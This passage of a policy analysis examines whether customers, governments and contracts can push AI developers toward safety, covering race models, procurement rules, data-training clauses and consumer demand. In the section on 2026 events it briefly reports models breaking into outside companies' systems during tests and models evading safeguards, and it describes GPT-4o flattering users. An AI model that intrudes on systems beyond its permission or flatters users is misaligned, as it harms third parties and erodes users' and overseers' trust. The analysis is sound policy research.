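### Competition among developers

Customers in the example gain power as switching gets easier, and switching is easiest when many developers offer similar models. But having many developers could create a different danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.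 Winning is worth an enormous amount, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that a competitor caused, so it may as well try to win.

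The model leaves customers one possible way to influence safety. If a firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer work, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A contract that promised customers several months of testing before every release might serve as such a commitment if breaking it were expensive.

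Taking money away from developers is a less promising tactic. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it also reduces the risk, because they can afford more safety work. Customers who stopped buying AI altogether could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. Most dissatisfied customers would instead switch to a competitor, and the model's result doesn't cover that case because it concerns a change in every firm's resources. The model also rewards firms for reaching AGI first, whereas real developers depend in the meantime on paying customers who can leave.

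The finding that more competitors mean more danger isn't robust. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite result with a different setup, in which players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In this setup, adding a second competitor creates the danger, and each additional player makes the competitors less reckless.

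*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives ordinary profits a larger role. In its model, two firms each earn more as their own technology improves and less as their competitor's does, and each decides when to stop developing. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than when the risk of disaster from continuing equals the percentage gain in profit. If another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firms may well continue. Customers could slow the race just by caring less about having the latest model. If that lowered the gain to 1%, the firms would stop. But if each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

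### Passing safety work to the integrator

Many customers buy from an integrator, and a requirement they place on it can have a perverse effect on the developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this with a model of regulation in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The developer moves first and chooses how much to invest in the performance and safety of its AI model. The integrator then improves both for its own market, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

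In their simplest case, revenue equals the final product's performance plus its safety, and each company gets half. If the developer adds d units of safety and the integrator adds i, their gains from safety are:

Developer: ½(d + i) − d²

Integrator: ½(d + i) − i²

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the next bit costs as much as its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The final product has a safety level of 0.5. The table, calculated from these formulas, shows the effects of different minimums. Performance stays the same throughout.

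| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Developer's gain from safety | Integrator's gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the integrator | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the integrator | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the integrator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

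A minimum safety level of 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though the product was already above that level. The developer knows that the integrator must reach 0.4 regardless, so it stops investing in safety, collects half the revenue from the integrator's work and earns slightly more than before. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A minimum of 0.6 does make the product safer, but the integrator does all the safety work and stays in business only because it also earns money from performance.

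With suitable minimums for both companies, the product is twice as safe as without a rule and both earn more. Each can invest knowing the other has to do its part. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the one-sided rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. The suppliers may then relax their own checks.

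Letting the companies negotiate how to split the revenue doesn't remove the problem. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares, and some rules still backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried. They also proved that if costs rise with the square of investment, and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without any rule, then some weak rule will backfire. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted that rules that apply only to integrators often leave the developer better off.

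In this model, if customers pay more for safety, both companies invest more. In the simplest case, doubling the revenue from safety doubles what each company adds. That supports the optimistic view, as long as customers do pay. But if hospitals only require their software supplier to meet a modest standard, their demand works like the minimum of 0.4, and the developer can leave the work to the supplier. A flow-down clause is closer to the rule for both companies because it also puts a requirement on the developer.

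The danger to customers is probably smaller than the simplest case suggests, because that case has only one developer and one integrator. A real developer serves thousands of companies and can't cut back on safety just because a few of them face strict customers. Cutting back would also risk losing business to other developers, which the model leaves out. In other respects the model is too optimistic, because it leaves harm to outsiders out of both companies' payoffs and assumes that revenue rises with safety, as though buyers could see it.

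Safety is also a single quantity in the model, so an integrator can always make up for what the developer leaves undone, which real integrators often can't do. Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software to summarize doctors' notes. The company can test the summaries and have people review them, but it can't easily find the weaknesses its software inherited from the developer's AI model.

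## The case that governments are a different kind of buyer

The US federal government buys nearly $700 billion of goods and services a year from outside suppliers. Polsky and Doty (2024) suggest that buying may be one of its most effective tools for regulating AI, in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*. Part of their argument is about money, but a government also has powers that no private customer has, and these are directly relevant to the problems that weaken scattered customers.

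### Powers that private customers lack

Private customers tend to leave the bargaining to others. Federal agencies might do the same, but the White House can order them all to make the same demand. In December 2025 its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and politically neutral. Every agency had to revise its purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for the new rules in October. OMB wants agencies to be able to end a contract if the supplier refuses to fix a violation. The rules are about political neutrality, but the White House could impose a requirement to test models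 for dangerous abilities in the same way.

A government also has reason to care about people who aren't customers, so it may pay for a safety measure that private customers would turn down because most of the benefit goes to others.

Governments can also check what they are buying. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, and that all five major US developers had agreed to give it early access. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security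 clearances to replace it.

A federal requirement can reach developers that sell to the government through an integrator. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a standard clause that makes contractors pass some of their duties to subcontractors handling government data. A hospital would have to negotiate with its software supplier for a similar clause. The government can also shut a supplier out of all its agencies at once, as President Trump ordered for Anthropic in February 2026.

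Timing is another advantage of government purchasing. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) points out that purchasing requirements can influence how a supplier designs a new weapon, while legal review determines whether a military may use it.

### Proposals to tie contracts to safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, sent the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) detailed advice when the Biden administration was writing rules for agencies' use of AI. *FLI Response to OMB* proposes that an agency define the conditions a system has to work under, including who will use it and what it must protect. The agency would then favor the bids that best reduced the risks under those conditions and penalize any use outside them. For example, an agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions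 about benefits couldn't later use it to decide who receives them.

Much of the institute's advice is about restraining the agencies. OMB's rules let an agency waive a safeguard that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and the institute feared that agencies would do so whenever a safeguard got in their way. It wanted agencies to send OMB extensive evidence for each waiver and a central office to supervise the officials who granted them. It also asked OMB to cover national security systems, which the rules exempted. These worries weaken the argument that a government will take harm to the public into account, because the agency doing the buying may put its own mission first.

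Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, went further in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that cyberattacks would become easier. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked President Trump to give federal contracts only to developers that had completed a government evaluation and received a "greenlight" for release. CAISI and its parent agency would design the tests, which would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and possibly other dangers such as models that evade human oversight. The scheme would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training compute in the past year or earned at least $500 million a year from AI.

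This proposal would use federal purchasing to change how a developer releases a model to all its customers. The developer would need clearance before any release, so private customers would get the tested model too. But a contract condition gives developers a reason to seek clearance only if they want federal work. The group also asked for a permanent enforcement office that could impose fines.

Trump chose a voluntary scheme instead. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, he asked developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline.

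A Senate bill introduced in September takes a narrower approach. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts totaling at least $100 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would apply only if the company, or the developer of the model it uses, had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to describe their security measures when they bid, recertify the information at least every 90 days, and report anything that posed an acute risk to national security within 72 hours. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that they would have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted on its own. The Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers than an ordinary customer can, but a company could report an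 alarming incident and still keep its contract. The bill is with the Senate Armed Services Committee.

### Agencies are fragmented too

A government's agencies don't all buy AI in the same way. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), federal agencies most often buy it as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. An agency that does this resembles a large business more than a state. The Pentagon also uses agreements outside the main federal purchasing rules, in which the two sides negotiate most of the terms. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a developer's bargaining position also changes when another contractor has built the developer's model into a larger system.

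Expertise in buying AI is scarce in government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials about their AI purchases. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), it reports that some officials had trouble finding data scientists to judge suppliers' proposals, and that agencies didn't regularly collect or share what they had learned. A team that negotiates a good testing clause may therefore never pass it on. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are also shrinking the staff who manage purchases.

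Some public buyers ask for few safeguards in their AI contracts. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These counts don't measure how strong the provisions are, and one good audit clause may do more than ten weak ones. But omitting such clauses can have serious consequences. Michigan's 2013 contract for a system to detect unemployment fraud had no meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits, and the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people.

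Kim and Kesari also examined a larger set of contracts, in which the median state AI contract is worth about $1 million. A leading developer would hardly notice losing that much, and the money usually goes to other companies, because the regular suppliers include consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture. Most states are therefore fragmented customers, and many buy from integrators.

Cities also have less help evaluating AI than some other products, according to *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025). When a city buys water treatment chemicals or emergency equipment, it doesn't need its own chemists and engineers, because federal agencies or standards bodies set the requirements and accredited independent laboratories test the products. Royall, who led technology evaluation for the city of San Antonio, argues that AI has published frameworks but no comparable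 system of laboratories and certification. San Antonio had to run nearly 30 pilot projects to find out that many products didn't suit it. For instance, some image or data classifiers trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on its streets. When the city wrote its own requirements into larger purchases, it lacked the market power to make them work.

Other cities can't always run the comparison themselves. Polsky and Doty describe an agency that was choosing between translation programs when one supplier refused to disclose its program's accuracy score, calling it proprietary.

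CAISI could fill part of this gap. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate models before agencies use them. The two plan to write checklists that other agencies can adopt, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. But a city can't learn whether a model writes accurate police reports from a test of whether it can help with a cyberattack. The lack of laboratories is a bigger obstacle to buying reliable products than to testing for catastrophic risks, because one national body can do that testing for everyone.

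### Whether developers need the business

A supplier can always decline to sell, and the sums at stake for the leading developers are modest. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of $35 billion in yearly revenue. If a safety review delayed a new model by a month and cost the company 4% of that month's sales, the company would lose about $117 million, more than the agreement could bring in over a year.

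A government's influence over a developer may be much larger than its share of the developer's revenue. Being excluded from government work can alarm a developer's private customers, as Anthropic has warned investors, and the developer can also lose the integrators that sell to agencies.

The best evidence on what AI companies want from the Pentagon predates the current market. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies of various sizes. These decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They wanted flexible contracts that they could negotiate quickly and revise during the work, and they disliked fixed requirements and rules unfamiliar in the commercial market. Bowne uses these findings to explain what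 draws companies to a buyer, and calls the explanation "optimal buyer theory".

A mandatory safety review is a fixed requirement, so on this account it would make the government a less attractive customer. An agency that badly wants the best model may drop the review to get it. Demanding very little probably makes companies more willing to sell, though it doesn't guarantee that all of them will. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their technology on classified networks for any "lawful operational use". The agreements show that major developers want the work when the customer asks for few restrictions, but they are little evidence of whether those developers would accept a demand for more testing.

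### A customer that can punish its suppliers

A government can use the powers that let it insist on safety to insist on other things too. Tillipman, who teaches government contract law at George Washington University, stresses that the government is "not an ordinary counterparty". Under the standard federal rules, it can end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work. A supplier that objects usually has to keep working and claim money later, so a court may rule on a disputed use of a model long after it has happened.

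Tillipman objects more broadly to making policy through contracts. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and officials can negotiate it without the public debate that a law would get. The government also interprets much of the law that its contracts refer to. If its interpretation changes, the protection a contract provides can change without anyone rewriting the contract.

Supporters of purchasing conditions share some of these concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants contracts to depend on safety reviews, but in *ARI Warns GSA Any Lawful Use AI Procurement Stipulation Poses Grave Risks*, it opposed a draft federal clause requiring models to be available for any lawful purpose. In a letter to Trump, it proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer under review.

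That safeguard would have been useful in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days. White House officials were concerned about Burns's links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, even though Burns had given up shares in the company to take the job. The episode shows that a quarrel over a contract can affect who runs the tests, though it doesn't show that CAISI's test results were biased.

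Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for which models the government should examine and decides which models meet it. Separating these two jobs would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers' money, carry out the assessments. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

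The government's priorities as a buyer also change with elections. Biden's 2023 order on AI stressed safety and civil rights and told OMB to write guidance on purchasing (Covington, *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment*, 2025). Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, and by the end of 2025 OMB was asking suppliers for political neutrality. A developer that had built an expensive testing program to win federal contracts would have had little assurance that the next administration would reward it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but Trump still directs the agencies, and the new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

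### What would decide between the two cases

The strongest evidence that government purchasing can change safety practices would be a developer that tested a model more thoroughly, or delayed it, to avoid losing public contracts. CAISI's early access to models isn't such evidence, because the developers agreed to it voluntarily. A contract condition would have to achieve something more, such as stopping the release of a model that failed testing.

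It also matters whether changes made for a government reach other customers. Polsky and Doty assume that technology companies don't want to sell substantially different AI systems in different places. But Royall notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced models tailored for government by 2025. If a developer can meet a requirement in its government version alone, the government gets a product safeguard and other customers get the same model as before.

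Evidence that a government can force developers to change would support the optimists' view of its power, but not their view that it improves safety, because the government could use that power to remove restrictions. To show that purchasing makes models safer, they would need to point to a safety requirement that stayed in force even when an agency found it inconvenient and after a new president with other priorities took office.

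A law might do better on both counts. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in November 2026 that would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before release, even if they sold nothing to the government. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before they could release a model. If Congress passed the bill, the government would no longer need its purchasing power to get models reviewed, though it could still use contracts to ask for more than the law required.

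## Which safety measures customers ask for and pay for

Companies mostly ask AI suppliers to protect the companies' own data, and consumers say they would pay for similar protection. There is much less evidence of demand for measures that protect other people, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. This may be partly because some surveys don't offer such measures as an answer.

### What companies say they look for

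Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, an online poll of 70 people, asked them to leave cost aside. Model performance and accuracy came first with 36%, followed by integration (29%) and data privacy and security features (23%). Someone who cared most about harm to the public could only choose "other". One person chose it and commented that the usual purchasing principles still apply to AI.

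Other surveys put data security higher. The research firm Futurum found that 51% of organizations counted data handling and privacy controls among their main criteria for choosing an AI supplier, just behind the supplier's expertise and ahead of price (45%). The consultancy KPMG surveyed business leaders in early 2026, and 91% said that "data security, privacy, and risk concerns" were the top influence on their AI strategy, according to Cybersecurity Dive. KPMG sells advice on managing such risks. The survey answer also combines three concerns, so some leaders may have been thinking of harm to outsiders. But 44% named cybersecurity and employee misuse as their most serious problems, both of which threaten the company itself. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026) also found that buyers of AI agents cared most about integration and security credentials.

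*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an a16z survey of 100 chief information officers, reports that security and cost had gained ground on accuracy and reliability as reasons to choose a model. One executive explained that all the models now did most tasks well enough, so price mattered much more. This executive could have given up a little performance for a more carefully tested model, but was looking for a lower price instead.

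In a survey covered by CFOtech, 36% of buyers said independent validation helped them trust a supplier. More chose clear explanations of how the product works (46%) and case studies with measurable results (41%).

### What companies buy

Purchases are better evidence of what customers value than survey answers, because respondents can name security without spending anything on it. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) of Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, combined a survey of about 500 US decision-makers with a model of the market. They estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, and attributed the rise to its lead in coding. A month later, a16z, an investor in OpenAI, ranked OpenAI first, but it also attributed Anthropic's growth to what its models could do.

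VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* interprets Menlo's figures differently, arguing that Anthropic's safety work makes Claude more predictable and that companies pay for predictability. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, praised Anthropic for putting security first. The software company GitLab said Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". These customers seem to value safety, but Palo Alto Networks also reported developing features 20% to 30% faster with Claude. Two customers' accounts can't show how much of Anthropic's growth came from safety and how much from better code. If VentureBeat is right, companies are paying for the part of safety research that makes a model more reliable for them.

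Companies also adopt new models quickly, which makes it expensive for a developer to delay one. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues found that 75% of the Anthropic customers they surveyed were already using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, the company's newest models, in production. According to an earlier Menlo report cited in PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think*, companies switch within weeks when a better model comes out.

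### What consumers would pay for

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, estimated how much consumers would pay for some of the promises a developer can make. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices, each between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether people might read the conversations, whether the company would train its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

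Zou estimated the dollar value of each feature by dividing its effect on people's choices by the effect of price. An extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan. A promise that no human would review the conversations made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it, so the promise was worth about $11 a month.

| Promise | Average value per month | Value for tasks that aren't sensitive | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
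|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The participants didn't actually have to pay these amounts. More than 80% of them said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more privacy tools, even when Zou compared people with the same level of concern. Consumers who don't know about a practice that affects them directly are unlikely to keep track of a developer's policy on testing or pausing.

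The experiment didn't include a promise that would mainly protect other people. The promise consumers valued most, a complete ban on human review, would protect their privacy but could make it harder to catch people who use a model for fraud or cyberattacks, since a developer may need staff to read suspicious conversations. Consumers might accept an exception for suspected crimes, but the imaginary plans didn't offer one.

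Trusting a developer more doesn't necessarily lead people to use its assistant, either. Among participants who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher. But ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, and Claude for 7%.

### Promises not to train on business data

Business customers' clearest success is probably the promise that developers won't train on their data. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* explains that companies feared such training could benefit their competitors or expose their information in someone else's output. OpenAI used to train on data that businesses sent through its programming interface unless they opted out. In March 2023 it stopped doing so by default, and said it had been collecting feedback from these customers. Microsoft promised the same to companies that bought OpenAI's models through its cloud.

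Other developers made similar promises. Legal Evolution's *Fine Print Face-Off* (2024) compared their commercial terms and gave OpenAI and Anthropic perfect scores for data protection. Amazon, Google and Mistral agreed not to use customers' data to improve their AI, though they didn't explicitly agree to keep it confidential. Cohere still claimed broad rights to use its customers' data.

Consumers got weaker data protections than business customers. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) analyzed the terms of six consumer generative AI services and found that training on users' data was the default. In 2025, Anthropic began training on consumers' chats unless they opted out, but kept business customers exempt.

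This difference is good evidence that business customers influenced the developers. Privacy law doesn't explain the difference, because it protects individuals at least as strongly as companies. Businesses had lawyers, trade secrets and large budgets, and many would have refused to buy without the promise. The Federal Trade Commission warned companies in February 2024 against quietly changing their privacy terms to allow AI training, as PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* reports. That was almost a year after OpenAI's change, so the warning can't have caused that change, though it may help keep such promises in place.

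The promise, a product safeguard, was also fairly cheap for developers, since they could still train on consumers' conversations.

Adobe's case is harder to judge. According to PYMNTS, customers feared that Adobe's updated terms gave it broad rights over their work, and the company responded by clarifying its policies and promising not to train AI on customer data. The complaints came first, but the clarification may only describe what Adobe was already doing.

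### What contracts say now

The best recent data come from Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026). Common Paper publishes free standard contracts for selling software and can see which terms the two sides change. The report covers 16,140 signed agreements sent by 2,223 companies. The table covers only cloud software contracts, and each year in it runs from June to June.

| Share of cloud software contracts that | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
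|---|---|---|---|
| mention AI | 38% | 47% | 53% |
| forbid the supplier to train AI on the customer's data | under 1% | 11% | 14% |
| give the supplier training rights | about 3% | about 3% | about 3% |

Customers have become more interested in whether suppliers train AI on their data. Still, only about a quarter of the contracts that mention AI forbid such training, and Common Paper's standard clause allows it on combined data once the supplier has removed identifying details. The sellers in these contracts are software companies of many kinds, so the figures are better evidence about integrators than about developers such as OpenAI.

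OpenAI and Anthropic had already given business customers this promise by the spring of 2024, when it was still rare in Common Paper's contracts, so the later spread of such bans can't explain the developers' change. Customers seem to be asking integrators for something that developers already offer. Their requests are also getting more precise. A cofounder of Lorikeet, a company that sells to regulated businesses, told Common Paper that customers' lawyers now ask where data goes and what each company in the chain may keep. An integrator can answer only if it knows what the developer does with the data, so this demand does reach the developer.

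In 2026 a fifth of the contracts contained a negotiated change to the standard AI terms, up from under 4% in 2024. Some changes favored the seller, for example by making the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output. Common Paper describes terms on data, liability, insurance and service. An optional AI addendum that can cover "ethical considerations" comes closest to protecting the public.

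Lawyers describe a similar pattern. Mondaq's *A Pragmatic Guide for Customers and Suppliers* calls the use of customer data for training often the most heavily negotiated point in an AI contract. A ban on using that data to train models that other people can use is becoming standard. The guide's second part adds that suppliers generally keep the right to improve their service with combined, de-identified data. Some emerging terms could also help people outside the contract, such as commitments by suppliers to disclose their systems' known limitations and requirements for human review in high-risk uses. If a hospital insists on a doctor checking the AI's output, for instance, its patients benefit.

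### Where the 92% figure comes from

One widely repeated statistic seems to contradict all this. PYMNTS reports that 92% of AI contracts claim rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needs, compared with a market average of 63%. It attributes the analysis to Stanford.

The figure comes from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a post on Stanford Law School's website. The post compares "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors" with ordinary software agreements, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. It doesn't give the number of AI contracts or name the suppliers. In April 2025, LawNext's *Olga Mack Named CEO of TermScout* reported that Mack was taking over as the company's chief executive. Stanford's name therefore gives the figure more authority than it deserves, because the data come from a company that Mack came to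 run.

The 92% figure also covers more than training. A supplier that studies customers' usage to improve its product claims rights beyond the immediate service, even if it never trains a model on their documents. The figure can therefore be accurate even if the leading developers keep their promises to business customers.

TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves training clauses out of its fairness ratings because suppliers' practices vary widely and many contracts don't mention training. TermScout's *Contract Signals Report* (2026) found "no model training" language in 27% of the technology sector's nondisclosure agreements, the contracts that companies sign before sharing confidential information. The number comes from a marketing page, but it fits the trend Common Paper found.

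### Cover for copyright claims

In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages. It said customers had been asking whether they could use the output without worrying about such claims. *Dream machine* (2026) lists similar promises from Adobe, Google and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own before the end of 2023.

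Customers' worries clearly played a part in developers' promises to defend them against copyright suits. So did competition, because a seller without such a promise would have looked riskier than its rivals. But developers also had their own reasons, since copyright owners were already suing some of them and a ruling against a customer could have damaged the developer's whole business. The developer would have wanted to influence these cases anyway, so offering to fight them cost less than it might seem.

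This promise moves the cost of a lawsuit from the customer to the developer without requiring any change to the model, but it may still encourage safer behavior. Microsoft's promise applies only if the customer leaves the product's filters on, which gives some protection to the artists and writers whose work a model might copy. A developer that pays for infringement also has a reason to prevent it. *Dream machine* observes that the companies without such promises are mostly those whose training data leave them most exposed to lawsuits.

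Mack's sample suggests that less prominent suppliers are less likely to cover copyright and similar claims by third parties. Only 33% of the AI suppliers in the sample did so, while PYMNTS reports a market average of 58%. Companies ask for this cover because copyright owners can sue them. They have no such reason to ask a developer to cover the victims of a cyberattack by another of its customers.

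### Cheap models from China

American companies' use of Chinese models shows how far a low price can outweigh concerns about a supplier. In 2025 few large companies used them. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that only 3% of the companies they surveyed had a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in live use. PYMNTS reported that DeepSeek had a 1% market share and that businesses were reluctant to use Chinese companies' online services. Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, found that 77% of companies considered a supplier's country of origin when choosing AI.

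By November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees were warning that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and worked well. Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). These examples show that concern about Chinese suppliers doesn't stop every major American company from using their models. But three companies don't show how common the practice is, and the chairs were arguing for restrictions on it.

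The companies may still care a great deal about their own data. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. A company that used DeepSeek's online service would send its data to DeepSeek, but it can keep the data to itself by running a downloaded model on its own computers. Choosing such a model is therefore consistent with the surveys, in which buyers put their own security near the top.

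Open weights mainly weaken protections for people other than the customer. A developer can't monitor a downloaded copy for misuse or withdraw it after discovering a danger, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The customer may also have no contract with the developer, and so no obvious way to ask for more testing.

### How users got GPT-4o back

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows that consumers can make a developer reverse a decision, and that they don't always ask for more safety. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model within days because users complained that it flattered them too much, according to VentureBeat. A flattering model may agree with false or dangerous beliefs, so these users were in effect asking for a safer model.

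Four months later, users pushed in the opposite direction. OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as less prone to flattery, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a warmer and more familiar assistant, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

This is strong evidence of customer influence, because the demand came before the change, no law required it, and OpenAI reversed a decision it had just made. It helped that the users all wanted the same thing and noticed its absence immediately, and that OpenAI still had the model and could easily bring it back. Customers who demand months of extra testing have none of these advantages.

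Some users had built their work around GPT-4o or preferred its writing, and OpenAI had removed it without warning, so it would be unfair to say that users were demanding a less safe product. But OpenAI gave them back a model with a known tendency to flatter, and the people most at risk from this may have been among those who missed the model most. The users' success was temporary, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

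### Customers' response to the events of 2026

Two events in 2026 gave customers a reason to react to developer-wide practices. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if its competitors carried on. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic's total number of business customers shows no visible drop after the February decision. VKTR, citing Ramp's figures, reports that in April more businesses used Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time. But Anthropic was also in its dispute with the Pentagon, some consumers were boycotting ChatGPT, and companies were buying Claude for coding. A few hundred customers could have left over the dropped commitments without a visible change in the total. VKTR also quotes the head of a software company who sees many models as interchangeable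 and decides whether to switch based on price and performance, which gives a customer like this little reason to read a developer's policy on pausing.

The break-ins are even harder to connect with sales. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, yet OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, Bloomberg reported. Anthropic had a weak quarter, but Mowshowitz doesn't list the break-ins among the causes. Alarmed customers also had few alternatives, because Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems too, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

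Quarterly revenue is too crude a measure to answer the question. A better test would compare how weekly spending changes after each disclosure among cautious customers, such as banks, and among other companies using the same models. Researchers could also check whether customers ask in new contracts for notice of such incidents or for proof that a developer keeps its tests separate from the internet.

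In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (September 2026), Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick recommended that companies require an independent assessment when they buy from outside suppliers and raise their concerns directly with developers.

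## What buyers get when they ask together

A company that follows Kornutick's advice has to persuade each supplier by itself. Buyers can also pool their demand by writing their requirements together and presenting them to all their suppliers. US state and local governments have been trying this with AI since 2023.

### How public agencies joined forces

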